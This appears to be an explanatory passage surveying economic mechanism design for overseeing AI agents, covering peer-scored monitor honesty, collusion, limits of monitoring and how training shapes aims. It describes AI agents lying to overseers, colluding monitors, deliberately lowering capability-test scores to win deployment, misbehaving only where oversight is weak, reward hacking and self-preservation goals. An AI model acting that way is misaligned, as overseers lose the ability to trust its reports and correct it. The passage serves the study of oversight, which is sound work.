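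The overseer scores each report by how well it predicts the other one. If a report implies probability q for what the other agent actually reports, the score is 2q minus the sum of the squares of all the implied probabilities. When the other agent is truthful, an agent with H expects a score of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for claiming L. An agent with L expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for claiming H. In both cases, the truth scores 2/9 higher on average. The overseer can then work out the state, ban the wrong actions and cancel the agents' preference for action 1.

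If each type has different beliefs about the other agents, a large enough multiple of this score can support any feasible plan. The result assumes that the overseer loses nothing by giving rewards, that rewards can be any size, and that the overseer knows what each type believes. The first assumption holds in training, but the second fails if the program clips rewards. The result shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Two agents that agreed to always claim H would average 7/9 each, compared with 2/3 if both were honest, although either could gain by breaking the agreement. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

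In experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy that a language model had lost through deceptive fine-tuning.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) points out that peer scores can fail to deter small lies when types vary continuously. The gain from a small lie can be proportional to its size, while a smooth score penalises it only in proportion to the square of its size. If a lie of size x gains the agent 0.1x and incurs a penalty of 100x², the agent benefits from any lie smaller than 0.001. Raising the penalty shrinks this range but does not eliminate it.

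### How much the overseer can measure

Bergemann and colleagues sort reward schemes by how precisely the overseer observes the action and the state. If she has no measure of either, rewards achieve nothing. If she has exact measures of both, she can set a reward for every combination of action and state and get any feasible behaviour she wants. The heating example lies in between, because she has an exact measure of the setting but no measure of t.

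Tian extends the framework to many time steps and to hidden actions, where rewards can depend only on public outcomes. He separates *monitoring capacity*, which is how informative the raw evidence is, from how the overseer uses that evidence. She can blur or ignore the evidence but can't make it more informative, so capacity limits which rewards she can offer. More capacity never makes her worse off if she can freely ignore information, but using everything she learns can make her worse off.

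In one of Tian's examples, the result of a capability test affects whether the overseer deploys the agent. The agent can score anything up to its true ability, η, and scoring s lowers its utility by (η − s)²/2. It values deployment at 1, and each extra point on the test lowers its chance of deployment by 0.5 if the overseer uses the result. An agent with an ability of 0.8 scores 0.8 if she never uses the result, 0.55 if she uses it half the time, and 0.3 if she always does. The test measures performance perfectly in all three cases. An overseer who always used the result could add the missing 0.5 back if she knew how much the agent valued deployment, but she is unsure of its aims.

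Limited measurement also restricts how strong an incentive can be. In Tian's model of staged autonomy, observable outcomes can create only a bounded incentive for a hidden action. If the action the overseer recommends needs a stronger incentive, the agent stops short of it. In the heating example, correcting a bias of 0.3 takes a reward that falls by 0.6 per unit of heat. If she can create a slope of only 0.4, every setting would stay 0.1 too high.

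### Aims that training changes

All these results treat an AI system as having preferences. To defend this, Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices. They offer three readings of "AI preferences". In the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. In the metaphorical reading, they are shorthand for stable choices, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT models often passed economists' tests of consistency and larger models chose more consistently. In the normative reading, they are a benchmark that systems competing in markets should approach, because others can exploit incoherent choices. Bergemann and colleagues concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, in which case their results hold for a given prompt.

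The literal reading causes a problem for the linear correction because the model adds a reward to the agent's fixed payoff, whereas training changes what the agent is disposed to do. If −0.6a is the only reward and training runs long enough, the agent learns to choose the lowest setting whatever the building needs. The correction fits better when training also penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy, as many methods for language models do. The starting policy then plays the role of the agent's own payoff. If its settings are normally distributed around t + b, a suitably scaled version of −2ba moves the mean to t.

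Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and tell it which rewards it will receive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, so the promised reward has to matter to the model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers it plausible that AI agents maximise payments minus costs, but acknowledges that this assumption partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them.

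An agent can behave as the theory predicts without understanding the rules. Bergemann and colleagues note that if developers retrain or remove systems they catch misbehaving, the policies that remain may be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak. This kind of selection helps less with the menu, because an honest monitor never triggers a trap. A monitor that learns only by trial and error therefore has to lie before it can discover the penalty for lying.

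Tian's framework lets an agent's aims change over time, including in response to its own actions and their outcomes. But it assumes that everyone knows the probabilities of these changes, and nobody knows them for a model in training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites evidence that reward hacking learned in one environment can generalise to broader misalignment, so a badly designed reward may worsen the aims that the next reward has to correct.

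*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that custom rewards can't be the whole solution, because they have not stopped models from developing self-preservation goals. It recommends using the economics of delegation instead. But that approach also works largely through rewards, so the same evidence counts against relying on it alone.

Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and report no experiments. In the closest practical work they cite, Kenton and colleagues (2026) had a second model criticise the acting model's work before a language model assigned the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether a biased monitor would choose honestly from a menu.

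*Alignment as equilibrium design* argues that designers who want good behaviour even where nobody can check it have to think about generalisation, or "moral character", which is how an agent trained where they can check its behaviour will act where they can't.
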